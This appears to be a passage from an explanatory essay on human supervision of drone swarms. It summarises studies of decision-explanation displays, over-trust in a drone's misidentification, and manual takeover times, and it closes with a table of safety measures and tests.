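People can catch some faults that a barrier does not cover, but only if they understand what the aircraft is doing. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested displays that explain drones' decisions during a search. The analysis covered answers from 78 online workers with no drone experience, who each watched one of five recorded missions, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Each recording lasted about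 90 seconds and stopped after a drone explained its behaviour.

The short display showed the event and the drone's response beside the drone's symbol on the map, for example that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. The detailed display added a box with camera pictures and changes in speed and height. When two drones reported events at once, 64 percent of the online workers who saw the short display understood both, compared with 48 percent of those who saw the detailed one. If the five groups were about equal in size, that is a difference of two or three people. The short display did not make the task feel easier. Its median workload score was 86, compared with 84.5 for the detailed display.

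In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Among the online workers, 87.5 percent understood what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23 percent of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5 percent when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted that there was a person. The display had made their beliefs match the drone's incorrect stored values.

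Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people trust the automation too much. The study can't establish this, because nobody watched a recording without an explanation. The false person was also hard to judge, and 10 of the 15 complaints about recognizing objects in the video came from that recording. Still, the result shows that an explanation does not by itself help people spot an error, even when most of them look at the video.

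They recommend showing operators evidence they can use to check an uncertain decision, and limiting each explanation to four important pieces of information. However, checking takes time. More than 80 percent of the online workers looked at the video or said they wanted to when there was one event, but only about 20 percent reported looking at both drones' video when there were two.

### Timing a takeover

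After noticing a problem, a supervisor still has to take control. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's fifth recording, a blinking symbol indicated that manual control was needed, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would take over. Because they were watching a recording, the study could not measure how long a takeover would have taken or whether it would have worked.

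Recent experiments measure parts of the process. *FleetScape* (2026) tests a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets. Pilots pause during the task to answer questions about what they see, what it means and what will happen next. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) records the time from an alert until a participant is ready to report the number, position and order of approaching hazards. Participants had no time limit and pressed a key when they felt confident, so the study measures how long they took to understand the hazards, not how long they would take to regain control of an aircraft.

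*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) examines how trust changed over time, using data from real flights in which remote pilots could take manual control from the ground. Engineers had flown these tests to develop and demonstrate the automation.

Far more takeover data exist for car drivers than for remote pilots. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, averaging 2.72. A drone at 12 metres a second would cover 33 metres in the average time and 237 metres in the longest. A remote pilot would also have to wait for the link and might need to work out which of several aircraft needed help, so the drivers' average would probably be too short a time limit for a drone takeover.

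A better experiment would give remote pilots unexpected takeovers with different link delays and fleet sizes. It should measure the time until the aircraft is back on a safe path, because a pilot can press "manual" quickly without knowing what to do next.

### Measures, mismatches and tests

| Measure | Mismatch it addresses | Test that would show it works |
|---|---|---|
| Control record on the aircraft | Stations differ over who holds control | Drop messages during handovers and time how long any screen is wrong |
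| Confirmed mode | The supervisor takes a requested mode to be in force | Block a mode command without warning and time how soon she notices |
| Transfer interlock | The new pilot's levers differ from the settings in force | Attempt transfers with each lever mismatched, including from a frozen console |
| Recheck of approved plans | The operator takes an outdated plan to be safe | Add traffic after approval and count the aircraft that still enter its path |
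| Rehearsal | The crew expects the wrong automatic behaviour | Have crews draw the lost-link route, then compare it with the one flown |
| Priority based on time left | The pilot and software act on different pictures of an encounter | Vary the link delay with real pilots, measure separation and ask who was flying |
| Limits from an unassisted baseline | Faulty assistance shifts the limits meant to contain it | Introduce faults and gusts with real pilots |
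| Explanations with evidence | The supervisor accepts the aircraft's error | Show the same error with and without an explanation and count who spots it |
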